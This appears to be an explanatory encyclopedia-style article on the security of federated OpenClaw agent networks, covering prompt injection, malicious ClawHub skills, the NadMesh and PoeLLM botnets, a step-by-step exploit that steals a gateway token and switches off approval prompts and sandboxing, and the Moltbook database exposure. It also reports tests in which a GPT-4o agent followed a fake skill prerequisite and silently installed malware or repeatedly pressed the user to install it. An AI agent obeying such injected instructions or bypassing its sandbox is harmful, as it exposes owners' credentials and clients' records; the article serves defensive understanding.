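# Security of federated networks of local AI agents: botnets, worms, sandboxing, least privilege, input validation and shared disclosure

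## What is a federated network of local AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools such as a web browser or a command line and act on the results. A local agent is one whose controlling software runs on its owner's computer or server, even if the model runs in a provider's data centre. Many people now leave such agents running all day, and agents with different owners take part in the same group chats, post on the same forums and install add-ons from the same catalogues. Agents that interact in this way, with no common administrator, form a federated network. A security problem on one machine can spread to others through ordinary text, and each owner has the authority to repair only their own machines.

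The obvious example is OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It had several earlier names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 40,000 active installations, based on OpenClaw's own telemetry from April 2026. The paper also argues that OpenClaw's design is common to a growing class of agent software, so most of what follows should also apply to its rivals.

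One owner's agent, together with the machine it runs on, is a node. (OpenClaw's manuals use "node" for a phone or second computer that the owner has linked to the agent. Here those are paired devices.)

### One message through one node

Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper runs OpenClaw on a small computer at home. A client in a Telegram group asks the agent to send the March invoice.

The message goes first to the gateway, the network service through which users and programs reach the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one gateway per machine holds the connections to all the messaging services, and by default it listens only to programs on that same machine. A stranger on the internet cannot connect to it directly but can still send it a Telegram message. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that an adapter for each service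 turns each incoming message into a uniform record of sender, text, attachments and channel details. In a network of agents, a channel is any place where agents read each other's messages, so this Telegram group is one if the client has an agent in it too.

The gateway then checks the sender. An unknown person who messages the agent privately gets a pairing code, and the gateway ignores the message until the owner approves them. For groups, the owner can list the permitted rooms and senders and can require people to mention the agent by name. These rules control who can trigger the agent, but by default OpenClaw also gives the model quoted replies and earlier messages in the thread, whoever wrote them. If the client is on the list and quotes someone who isn't, the model still reads the quoted text.

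The software now assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the opening part is built from a base prompt, a prompt for the installed skills, and the workspace files, which are text files of instructions or memory in a folder on the owner's disk. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists one file for operating rules, one for persona and limits, and one about the owner, all of which load at the start of every session. A file of long-term memory loads only in the owner's private session. The agent can also write to this folder, which is how it remembers anything from one day to the next.

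So the owner's standing rules, the client's request and the stranger's quoted remark all end up in the same text. Zhang and colleagues observe that, in the March 2026 version, nothing checks the integrity of the workspace files when they load, and the model does not sort what it reads by provenance (the record of who or what a piece of data came from). OpenClaw puts boundary markers around fetched pages and other outside content, but the markers are also text that the model has to interpret.

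The model replies with an answer or with a tool call, which is a structured request to, for example, read a file or run a command. The software checks that the request is correctly formatted, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which may then make another tool call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle as the core of every AI agent. The bookkeeper's agent searches a folder, finds the invoice, attaches it to a reply and stops. The gateway saves the exchange to disk.

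All of this happens with the bookkeeper's authority. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, commands run on the owner's machine without an approval prompt, which the developers consider a deliberate convenience rather than a flaw. The agent starts looking for files in the workspace folder, but a tool call that gives a full path can reach other files on the machine unless the owner has turned on isolation. If a command uses the bookkeeper's mail account, the mail provider can't tell the agent's action from the bookkeeper's own.

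An agent may act without receiving a message. OpenClaw can run scheduled turns in which the model reads a short checklist file and decides whether anything needs doing. Zha and Wang (2026) single out this feature in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* because text that has gotten into such a file returns to the model's context hours later without anyone sending a message.

In the evening the bookkeeper installs a skill so that the agent can handle tax forms. A skill is an add-on of instructions, and sometimes code, that gives an agent a new ability. *ClawdPwned*, a paper on malicious skills, describes them as extensions that grant access to tools, credentials and system resources. Skills come from a registry, a public catalogue, and OpenClaw's is called ClawHub. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, reports that ClawHub added automated screening after researchers published findings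 of malicious skills in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues found no mandatory human review, and an installed skill has all the agent's privileges. OpenClaw tells owners to treat their skill folders as trusted code. It also tells them, as TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* reports, to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them, which is consistent with the first piece of advice only if owners do read them.

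### What "federated" means

"Federated" refers to ownership. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, because everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its power to use them. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines.

A gateway may run several agents, and by default an agent outside a sandbox can read and message the sessions of all the others. This is a multi-agent system, but one owner is responsible for all of it. Federation begins when the bookkeeper's agent and the client's agent join the same Telegram group. Each reads text the other produced, and each has its own administrator, software version and settings. Even if the bookkeeper's agent is up to date and locked down, the client's may be running an old release with every setting at its default, and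 the bookkeeper cannot check. Email has worked this way for decades, with independently run servers passing messages to one another, but an agent, unlike a mail server, may run commands in response to a message.

Zha and Wang describe a mismatch between how the assistant is designed and how it is used. The design assumes that messages come from one trusted operator, which may be reasonable for a personal assistant. But owners then place the assistant in group channels, where it sees text from untrusted people and agents.

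Agents in a federated network exchange messages and skills, and two neighbouring nodes may use models from different companies. The agents don't train any models, which distinguishes the network from federated learning. In federated learning, many machines train one shared model, typically by computing updates on their own data and sending them to a coordinator that combines them.

A federated network differs from a fleet of agents that one company runs for itself mainly in who can act when something goes wrong.

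| | Company fleet | Federated network |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a flaw | The IT department can update every machine | Each owner decides whether and when to update |
| Revoking credentials | An administrator can cancel the agents' accounts | Each owner must cancel their own |
| Seeing the logs | The company can collect them in one place | Transcripts and logs stay on each owner's disk |
| Switching nodes off | An administrator can stop any agent | Each owner can stop only their own |

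The left-hand column describes a well-managed company, which many are not. EM360Tech, a trade publication for company technology managers, points out that firms grant their agents permissions deliberately but sometimes too generously, and that the agents' activity is observable "at least in principle". Still, somebody in the company has the authority to fix these problems. In the federated case, a few outsiders have partial powers. A model provider can cancel a key, a messaging service can suspend an account, and a registry can withdraw a skill. But if the bookkeeper installed that skill last week, withdrawing it does not by itself delete the file from the bookkeeper's disk.

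### The security terms

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because instructions and information reach the model in the same form. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* stresses that the attacker doesn't need to be able to message the agent, because even an agent that takes messages only from its owner reads web pages, emails and attachments that can carry the instructions. If the client's invoice request had included a PDF with a hidden line telling the agent to forward the whole folder, that line would have entered the model's context along with the rest of the request.

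A botnet is a set of compromised machines that an attacker directs together, for instance to flood a website with traffic or to steal passwords. The machines receive their orders through a link called command and control. Defenders focus on this link because cutting it stops the attacker from directing the machines. A company's agents resemble a botnet in that they also coordinate and take direction from a centre. The difference, according to EM360Tech, is that a botnet's operator took control of the machines without permission, whereas the company granted its agents their access. EM360Tech adds that an attacker can hijack a legitimate agent, whose behaviour can then start to look like a botnet's.

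A worm is an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next without further work by the attacker. Conventional worms usually exploit a programming error. An agent worm can instead spread as text that one agent writes and another follows as instructions. Researchers have tested this possibility in laboratories.

The remaining terms describe defences. A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, processes and network that a program can reach. A model can ignore an instruction in a workspace file to stay out of the tax folder, but it can't open that folder if the sandbox doesn't contain it. OpenClaw's sandbox is off until the owner switches it on.

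Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its present task needs, for only as long as it needs them. An agent that sends invoices needs to read the invoice folder and email known clients. It doesn't need the bookkeeper's saved passwords or permission to send mail at 3 a.m. OpenClaw's own guidance is to start with the smallest access that works and widen it with experience.

Input validation is checking data against rules before a program acts on it. OpenClaw checks the data that arrives at the gateway and the arguments of each tool call. If a tool expects a number and the model supplies a paragraph, the check can stop the call. But a command to delete every invoice has the same form as a command to list them, so a check on form passes both.

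### What an attacker gains, and how

The most obvious gain is computing power. A node is a machine that is usually on, and it may have an expensive graphics processor if its owner hosts a model there.

Most owners pay a provider each time their agent uses a model, and keep the access key on the same machine as the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis* notes that an attacker who can read the files could run up charges and use the provider's services under the owner's identity.

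Other credentials are probably worth more. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists what may be on the disk: tokens for the gateway, logins for messaging accounts, and access tokens for services connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data. Saved transcripts can contain passwords that the owner pasted into a chat. Someone who controls the gateway may also gain access to paired devices, including the camera, screen recording or location on some of them.

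The last gain exists only in a network. A captured node keeps its name, its accounts and its place in the group chat, so neighbouring agents keep reading its messages as before. Zhang and colleagues observe that agents routinely act on information from peers without distinguishing it from instructions from their owner or system. An attacker who controls the client's agent is therefore well placed to influence the bookkeeper's agent.

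An attacker can get in over the network by connecting to a service that the machine exposes. This may be the gateway or a model server, which is a program such as Ollama that answers requests to a model hosted on the machine. By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts only local connections and requires a password or token. But owners may expose it to the network so they can reach their agent from elsewhere, and later counts of exposed machines suggest that many do.

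An attacker can reach nodes through shared services, by planting a malicious skill in a registry or taking over a service that many agents consult. The nodes then fetch the attack themselves. Plugins, which extend the gateway, are especially sensitive because they run inside the gateway's process.

An attacker can also misuse an agent by sending it messages, without exploiting a software flaw. OpenClaw's developers write that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They advise owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to rely on the model's judgement last, because they assume someone will manage to manipulate it.

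## How are exposed machines turned into a botnet?

The easiest machine to recruit is one that accepts connections from anyone. The largest study of such machines, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, covers the model server Ollama. SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that probes internet addresses and records what responds. Over 293 days of scanning in 2025, they found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries.

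Most of these servers would be of little use in a botnet. The total includes every server that responded at least once, and 36% responded only once. But about 23,000, or 13%, appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. By one method of classification, 56% of the servers were on the networks of telecom companies, which include home internet providers. Websites tend to trust traffic from home addresses, so an attacker can partly disguise traffic by routing it through one.

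Over 48% of the servers listed tool calling among their capabilities. SentinelLABS considers tool-enabled servers without authentication the most serious risk in the study, because a stranger who can prompt such a model may be able to make it take actions. However, the listed capabilities don't show whether any software is connected to carry out the tool calls.

A stranger can profit from an exposed model server by sending it work while the owner pays for the electricity. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation that searched for exposed AI services, tested them and resold access at 40 to 60% below the normal price. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, and attempts began within hours of a server appearing in public scan results. Servers exploited this way are not yet bots, because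 the attacker can use the model but can't run other programs on the machine.

### Counting exposed OpenClaw instances

The published counts for OpenClaw range from 88 to 135,000, all from the first three months of 2026.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 instances on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched for control panels whose page title used one of the software's two earlier names, so it would have missed any that already used the new name. The figure of 135,000 comes from the security rating firm SecurityScorecard in February. On 31 March, Censys counted 63,070, this time using application-layer fingerprinting, which identifies a program by how it responds. Both later figures come secondhand from longform.social, which presents them as a fall of roughly 53% in six weeks.

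The number may well have fallen, but subtracting one company's total from another's can't show that. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), which covers SecurityScorecard's report of 9 February, mentions only tens of thousands of instances open to takeover. These could be a subset of the 135,000, or an earlier figure from a fast-growing count.

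A count of instances also depends on the period it covers. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports for the security company Bitsight that its scanners saw more than 30,000 instances between 27 January and 8 February. An instance that was online for one afternoon could count as much as one that ran the whole time.

The lowest figure shows how much the count depends on the definition of "exposed". Modat's *Moltbot unmasked* started from 1,487 machines that announced OpenClaw through mDNS, a protocol devices use to find each other on a local network. On 28 January, the company could reach the control panels of only 88 of these machines on the ports they announced.

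A reachable panel isn't necessarily open. Censys found that most of the instances in its January count still required a token, a secret string that proves the visitor may use the gateway. But a scan of public addresses can miss agents whose owners reach them through a tunnel, a relay service that forwards traffic without opening a port. The 63,070 exposed instances on 31 March outnumber the roughly 40,000 active installations in OpenClaw's April telemetry, so either the telemetry misses many installations or the scan counted many that nobody was using. The safest conclusion is that tens of thousands of gateways were reachable in early 2026, and that an unknown but smaller number would have let a stranger in.

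### What the default settings are

Neither program is open to the internet by default on an ordinary computer. According to Ollama's documentation, the server listens on 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach, and the owner has to change one setting to open it to a network. Owners can also expose the server when they run Ollama in a container, a package that gives a program its own files and network address. One of Ollama's example container commands publishes the server's port on the host machine, and someone who copies the command may not realize this.

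Guides to OpenClaw contradict each other about which connections its gateway accepts by default. OpenClaw Hub's *Security Checklist* warns that the gateway listens on every network interface. The project's own page, *Security*, says that a regular installation accepts only local connections, while the container image also accepts outside ones. The warning is therefore correct only for the container image, which needs this setting because a program that listens only inside its own container can't receive traffic from outside it.

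OpenClaw's *Network exposure* adds that setup generates a token even when the gateway is only for local use, and that OpenClaw will not start a gateway that listens more widely unless the owner has configured authentication. The current documentation doesn't establish how every release behaved in January.

Many other self-hosted AI programs have weaker defaults. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) reports that the security company Intruder examined about a million exposed services and found many projects that leave authentication off until the owner enables it. One example was an exposed copy of Flowise, a program for building chatbots and agents. Visitors could not read its stored passwords but could use the tools connected to them.

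### Reaching an agent through its owner's browser

By default, an OpenClaw gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, so scanners can't reach it. In early 2026, however, two flaws let a web page connect to a gateway with this setting.

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes the earlier flaw. "RCE" stands for remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run programs on someone else's computer. Suppose that the bookkeeper from the previous section runs a vulnerable version and follows a link to an attacker's page.

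1. The page opens OpenClaw's control panel in the background, using a link that names the attacker's server as the gateway. The panel saves this address without asking.
2. The panel connects to the new address immediately and sends the bookkeeper's token with the connection request. The attacker now has the token but can't use it from outside, because the real gateway accepts only local connections.
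3. The attacker's page is still running in the bookkeeper's browser, which is on the same machine as the gateway. A script on the page opens a connection from there.
4. Browsers normally restrict what one site can do with another, but they leave this check to the server for WebSockets, a type of connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. OpenClaw's gateway did not check which site the request came from. It accepted the connection and the stolen token.
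5. The token carries an administrator's rights. The script uses them to turn off approval prompts and to move commands out of any sandbox and onto the machine itself.
6. The script tells the gateway to run the attacker's command.

According to depthfirst, all this takes milliseconds once the page has loaded, and the bookkeeper doesn't have to type or approve anything. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) confirms that local-only gateways were vulnerable. In the fifth step, the attacker got around the sandbox by changing the setting that made commands run inside the container. The gateway let anyone with an administrator's token do this, so the attack didn't depend on a weakness in the container itself.

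OpenClaw fixed the token leak in version 2026.1.29 by requiring the user's confirmation before the panel connects to a new gateway. Web pages could still open connections to the local gateway, and within a month another company had found a way to exploit those connections.

The press calls this later flaw ClawJacked. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published on 26 February, describes a script that guesses the owner's password instead of stealing a token. The gateway limited wrong guesses from other machines but neither limited nor logged those from local connections. In Oasis's tests, a page in an ordinary browser could make hundreds of guesses per second. After guessing correctly, the script registered itself as a trusted device, which the gateway approved automatically for local connections. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25.

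The owners at risk from this attack were those who had chosen a password themselves. Trying a list of common passwords takes under a second at that speed, but guessing would not work against the long random token that setup now generates. Oasis Security's claim that any website could take over an agent in this way is therefore a little too strong. Tenable's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) uses the name ClawJacked for the earlier flaw, so an owner who looks up the name there could wrongly conclude that version 2026.1.29 is enough.

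Both companies demonstrated their attacks on their own systems, and neither reports a case in which criminals used them. A botnet operator could put such a script on a busy website, but each victim would still have to visit the page, whereas scanning for machines that are already exposed requires no action from the victim.

### How NadMesh recruits machines

NadMesh is a botnet built on this kind of scanning. The researcher German Fernandez first documented its attack software in June 2026. In July, XLab, the research laboratory of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, published *NadMesh Botnet Analysis*, a detailed account of the operation from finding a machine to keeping control of it.

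The operator starts by building a list of likely targets. A script searches Shodan, a public search engine for internet-connected devices, for Ollama and other AI programs such as ComfyUI, which generates images, and n8n, which automates workflows. The results go into a queue on the controller, the server that directs the bots. Each entry is a range of addresses with a priority.

| Priority | What the bots scan |
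|---|---|
| 50 | Every address where they found something exploitable in the past seven days |
| 20 | Exploitable addresses from the past 24 hours, and AI services from Shodan |
| 10 | Random blocks within the networks that have produced the most finds |
| 5 | Random blocks, many of them in the ranges of cloud providers |
| 0 | A random block that a bot picks for itself when the queue is empty |

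A bot takes an entry from the queue and tries about 30 ports at each address. When a port responds, the bot identifies the program running there. If it recognises a weakness, it marks the address as dangerous and attacks. QiAnXin XLab lists more than 20 attack methods. If the control interface of Docker, the most common software for running containers, is open to the internet, the bot can use it to start a container that runs the attacker's program. The bot can also run scripts through the console of Jenkins, which automates the building of software. On machines that accept remote logins, it tries weak passwords.

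Once inside, the program searches the machine for credentials. It collects keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the files where developers commonly keep passwords. It also takes tokens for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. The program records which AI models and MCP tools the machine can use, and sends all of this to the controller.

The program then makes itself hard to remove. It adds a key that lets the attacker log in again, hides copies of itself in several folders and creates scheduled tasks that restore whatever the owner deletes. Datadog Security Labs' *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026), an independent analysis of the same botnet, describes a script that checks every 30 seconds whether the program is missing and, if so, downloads it again. Each build also has a different file fingerprint, so antivirus software that recognises one build may miss the next.

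The results of each scan determine where the bots look next. Every five minutes, a script ranks blocks of 65,536 addresses by the number of exploitable machines found in them over the past day. From the top 50, it adds 2,000 smaller blocks to the queue, containing up to 512,000 addresses in total. Another script sends the bots back to individual dangerous addresses every 15 minutes, starting with the ports of AI programs. Searching near earlier finds makes sense if exposed machines cluster, for example because one company has set up many servers in the same careless way. A service exposed for only an afternoon may therefore still be scanned if a machine at a nearby address has been exposed for longer.

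However, if ten attempts to install the program on one machine produce no result, the controller treats the machine as a honeypot (a decoy that researchers set up to observe attackers), and the bots avoid it from then on.

The bots would keep scanning for new victims, at least for a while, if their controller were cut off. Datadog Security Labs ran a July version of the program in isolation for two minutes, and it tried to connect to 742 addresses without receiving any orders. Blocking the operator's servers would still slow the spread, because new victims need somewhere to download the program from.

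### Why exposed tools and cloud keys come first

The first attack method on the controller's list targets exposed MCP servers. An MCP server answers two standard requests, one that lists its tools and one that calls a tool by name. An attacker usually needs a separate method for each program, but these two requests work on every MCP server. The bot requests the list, picks out tools whose names suggest they run commands, read files or query databases, and calls them. If one of them runs commands, the bot gains control of the machine without exploiting a software bug.

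The protocol makes authentication optional, and many operators omit it. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026, four days after Censys began looking, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Roughly 90 of the April services advertised a tool with a name like "run command", and 39 used the exact name that NadMesh looks for. Censys did not call any of the tools, so some may be decoys or may not work. Another 1,056 services advertised direct access to databases.

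Ninety is a small number for a botnet's top-ranked target. The ranking probably reflects how little effort an attempt takes and how useful a success is, since a server that runs commands for an agent often has access to other systems.

Datadog Security Labs showed that this part of the program works. Its researchers connected the program to a fake MCP server with one harmless tool that was described as running commands. The program listed the tools, chose that one, called it and sent the result to a fake controller. The lab's servers were built to accept everything, so the thousands of calls in half a minute don't show how often this happens on the real internet.

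Cloud keys are worth more to an attacker than the machine that holds them. An attacker with the bookkeeper's AWS key may be able to rent hundreds of computers at the bookkeeper's expense, and the key keeps working after the bookkeeper has wiped the disk. QiAnXin XLab concludes from the list of stolen items that credentials and access are the real goal.

Attackers in other campaigns have used stolen credentials to fund further attacks. According to TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, attackers took more than 50,000 credentials from 19,000 servers in ten days in November 2026 and used stolen cloud accounts to pay for more servers and scanning. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports on a campaign that pooled stolen AI provider keys for the same purpose.

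### What researchers saw and what the operator claimed

NadMesh's size is much less certain than its design. The most widely repeated figure, 3,811 unique AWS keys, comes from the operator's dashboard, which XLab screenshotted on 10 July. Nobody outside the operation has confirmed the figure.

The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) finds that the numbers on the dashboard are inconsistent. One counter shows 17,700 installations in total, while another shows 95,700 in the past 24 hours. The dashboard lists 16 active bots in one place and 12 in another. It also lists 12,100 exploitable MCP services, more than half of those Censys could reach in May, but the latest 100 records of stolen information contain none. An operator might inflate such figures to impress buyers, or the software might count badly. Either way, the figures are poor evidence of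 how much was stolen.

XLab's own sensors recorded more modest numbers, with the count of addresses spreading NadMesh rising from almost zero in late June to around 139 a day in the first week of July. This is not a count of infected machines either, because a sensor detects only the bots that contact it.

Docker accounted for 30.31% of the attack traffic the sensors recorded, Jenkins for 22.28%, and MCP, the controller's top priority, for 0.78%. So AI services matter a great deal in choosing targets and deciding what to steal, but the bots mostly try to break in through older kinds of software.

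OpenClaw's gateway uses port 18789 by default, which is not on QiAnXin XLab's list of ports that NadMesh scans. The bookkeeper's agent would more likely be compromised through something else on the same machine. An exposed Ollama server would attract the bots, but Datadog Security Labs saw NadMesh only probe Ollama, not take over a machine through it. An open Docker interface on the same machine would be much more dangerous.

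### Software flaws and missing authentication

PoeLLM, another botnet from 2026, depends more on software flaws. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) reports that it had infected more than 3,400 servers by October and uses them to mine cryptocurrency and look for new victims. Many of the victims ran LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to various AI providers. The bots probably got in through a flaw that made LiteLLM run a command supplied from outside. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* notes that a fix had been available since April. The botnet also infected Ollama servers, but the researchers have not explained how.

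The bots find their controller by reading a poem on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Four words in the poem stand for the four numbers of the controller's address. When defenders block one server, the operator edits the poem and the bots move to the next. This had happened 11 times by the time of the report.

An owner can close some of these routes by updating and others only by changing a setting.

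| Way in | Does it need a software flaw? | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending work to an exposed Ollama server | No | Local connections only, or a login in front of the server |
| Calling an exposed MCP command tool | No | Authentication, or removing the tool |
| Open Docker, Jenkins or Redis controls | No | Authentication, or no public access |
| Guessing a weak login password | No | Strong passwords or keys |
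| LiteLLM command flaw | Yes | Version 1.83.7 or later |
| OpenClaw token leak | Yes | Version 2026.1.29 or later |
| OpenClaw password guessing | Yes, together with a guessable password | Version 2026.2.25 or later |

NadMesh mostly attacks services with missing or weak authentication. About 71% of the attack traffic that XLab recorded targeted Docker, Jenkins, Telnet services with weak passwords, and Redis, a database that many people run without a password. The Hacker News points out that no patch fixes any of these weaknesses. NadMesh also uses some known software flaws, including one in the programming notebook Marimo that attackers began to exploit within hours of its disclosure.

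After the break-in, the malware needs almost no further vulnerabilities. It reads credentials that the compromised account is allowed to read, creates scheduled tasks with the system's own scheduler and scans other machines over an ordinary internet connection. An owner who finds it should therefore assume that every credential on the machine has been stolen. The Hacker News advises isolating the machine and revoking the old keys immediately, but removing the malware completely before issuing new keys, because otherwise it will steal those too.

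## What if a service all the agents share is compromised?

An attacker who controls a service that many nodes already use doesn't have to scan for victims, as a botnet like NadMesh does, because the nodes download the attack themselves. A federated network has no common administrator, but its nodes still share services. Owners install skills from the same registry, their agents read the same forums, and some skills update themselves from a single website. None of these services can log in to the bookkeeper's machine, but the agent downloads what they publish and often acts on it. A gateway that accepts only local connections doesn't prevent this, since the agent makes the connection itself.

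ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, is the largest of these central points. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that it grew from fewer than 2,000 skills in January 2026 to nearly 50,000 in April. Attackers arrived within weeks of its launch.

### How ClawHavoc filled the registry

According to Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by a Chinese security company's response team, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January 2026 and posed as a trading bot. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account. The next day the security company Koi disclosed the campaign and named it ClawHavoc. Koi (2026) had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign.

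*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that publishing on ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. ClawHub did not tie accounts to verified identities, so the attackers' accounts looked like any other newcomer's.

The attackers disguised their skills as tools that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 29 with names that were misspellings or variants of ClawHub's own. Another 17 offered to connect an agent to Gmail, Google Sheets and similar services. Antiy CERT found skills with 500 or 700 lines of documentation, probably written with AI. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, which put their skills above legitimate ones in the listings.

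By 5 February, Antiy CERT had counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, more than three times Koi's count four days earlier. Koi had examined the skills on offer at the time, whereas Antiy CERT searched ClawHub's history, including packages that were already gone. Antiy CERT also counted malicious skills of every kind, including some that Koi had kept separate from ClawHavoc because they worked differently. The higher count therefore doesn't show that the campaign grew that much. Koi's total had reached 824 by 16 February, but the registry had nearly quadrupled by then. Other audits give different figures, partly because they applied different tests. *ClawdPwned*, for example, identified only 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556.

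In all the counts, a few publishers were responsible for most of the malicious packages. Two accounts uploaded 90% of the packages on Antiy CERT's list. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns.

### What persuaded owners and agents to run it

The ClawHavoc attack began when someone followed the instructions in a skill's "Prerequisites" section to install a helper program. Downloading the skill did no harm by itself, and the attack didn't exploit a software flaw. Windows users got a link to an archive, with its password printed beside the link. The archive was password-protected to stop antivirus programs from looking inside. Mac users got a command that downloaded and ran the malware when pasted into a terminal.

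Antiy CERT argues that this worked well on technically skilled people. Someone who would never open a strange email attachment may install an unfamiliar component without much thought, because AI tools often need one.

The agent could also persuade the user to install the program. Trend Micro studied 39 skills that overlapped heavily with Koi's list and found that the agent read the fake requirement, visited the attacker's website and fetched the installation instructions. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent then identified the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, it either installed the program silently or repeatedly prompted the user to install it. Trend Micro gives no success rates, and newer models may behave differently. But these prompts are worrying even if they're rare, because they come from an assistant the user already relies on. If the bookkeeper had asked for a spreadsheet skill, the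 request to install a "driver" would have come from the bookkeeper's own assistant, in the middle of a task the bookkeeper had assigned.

The user could still stop the attack at several points. In Trend Micro's test, macOS rejected the program because no registered developer had signed it. If the user insisted on running it, a fake window asked for the Mac's password. The malware then requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. OpenClaw users might already have granted that permission.

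### What it stole

The Mac malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Koi, it takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions and keys for logging in to other machines. Trend Micro also saw it copy documents from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. For the bookkeeper, those could include clients' tax records.

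The two samples that Trend Micro analysed did not steal the file where many OpenClaw users store their AI provider keys, but a weather skill outside the main campaign did. Koi found that the skill fetched forecasts as normal while also reading OpenClaw's settings and sending them to an outside address.

Most of ClawHavoc therefore stole from victims rather than recruiting their machines into a botnet. The version of Atomic Stealer that Trend Micro described did not install itself to survive a restart. But an attacker could build a botnet from some of the skills. According to Unit 42, those that posed as automatic updaters added a scheduled task that kept the attacker connected after the owner had removed the skill. Two others contained a working prediction-market tool with a hidden connection that let the attacker type commands on the victim's machine.

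The number of victims is unclear. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still online on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total. But the attackers were inflating download counts, and a download led to an infection only if the owner or the agent then installed the fake prerequisite.

### Skills that contain no malware

A skill can also be harmful without any malicious program. Its text contains harmful instructions, and the agent carries them out with the tools and permissions it already has.

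VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, reports in *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) on a skill presented as the first AI religion. Its installer wrote reminders into two of the agent's workspace files. Deleting the skill might not remove those lines, in which case the agent would keep reading them in every session. The skill was presented as harmless, but the same method could add a standing instruction to run every command without asking. *MalSkillBench* found two other skills that redefined an agent's identity and goals.

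Some instruction-only skills make money for the people behind them. Unit 42 found one that posed as a financial adviser. Before answering any question about money, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that paid the publisher. Another skill instructed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator planned to buy first at the lowest price, then let outsiders mistake the agents' coordinated activity for genuine demand.

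| | Skill that leads to malware | Skill with only hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What does the harm | A program that runs on the machine | The agent, using its own tools |
| Role of the model | It may refuse to install the program but can't restrain it afterwards | It may refuse at any step |
| What an antivirus program can find | The program, if it recognises it | Usually nothing |
| What may remain after the owner deletes the skill | The program and its scheduled tasks | Altered workspace files |

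ClawHavoc fell between the two. Many of its packages contained only text, because the malware was on another website, and VirusTotal gave a benign rating to one of the skills Trend Micro studied.

### What Moltbook's database exposed

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, while people mostly watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw. An owner signs up an agent by sending it a link to Moltbook's skill file, which the agent reads and follows.

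On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook's site sent to every visitor. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules about what each visitor may read and change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so anyone with the key could read and write all of it.

An attacker who only read the data would have obtained 1.5 million access tokens, and could have used each one to post or send messages as the agent it belonged to, including the site's most popular members. The database also held about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained working credentials for other services. If an agent had shared an OpenAI key in a private message, its owner could have lost money through a service unrelated to Moltbook.

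Wiz also changed an existing post as a test, and could still do so after Moltbook's first fix had closed off the private data. This was more dangerous than being able to read the data, because an attacker could have put instructions into posts that agents already read and trusted. Fortune (2026) suggested that potentially millions of agents might have picked up such instructions and followed them automatically.

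"Millions" is probably too high. The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, and the site had no way to distinguish an agent from a person with a script. Many of the accounts may have had no machine or tools behind them. A planted post would also have worked only on agents that both read and obeyed it. Even so, a few thousand agents with access to their owners' files would be a valuable target, and an attacker could try to reach them all with a single edit.

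Moltbook closed the last hole just over three hours after Wiz first made contact. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the data before then, but that doesn't rule out exploitation.

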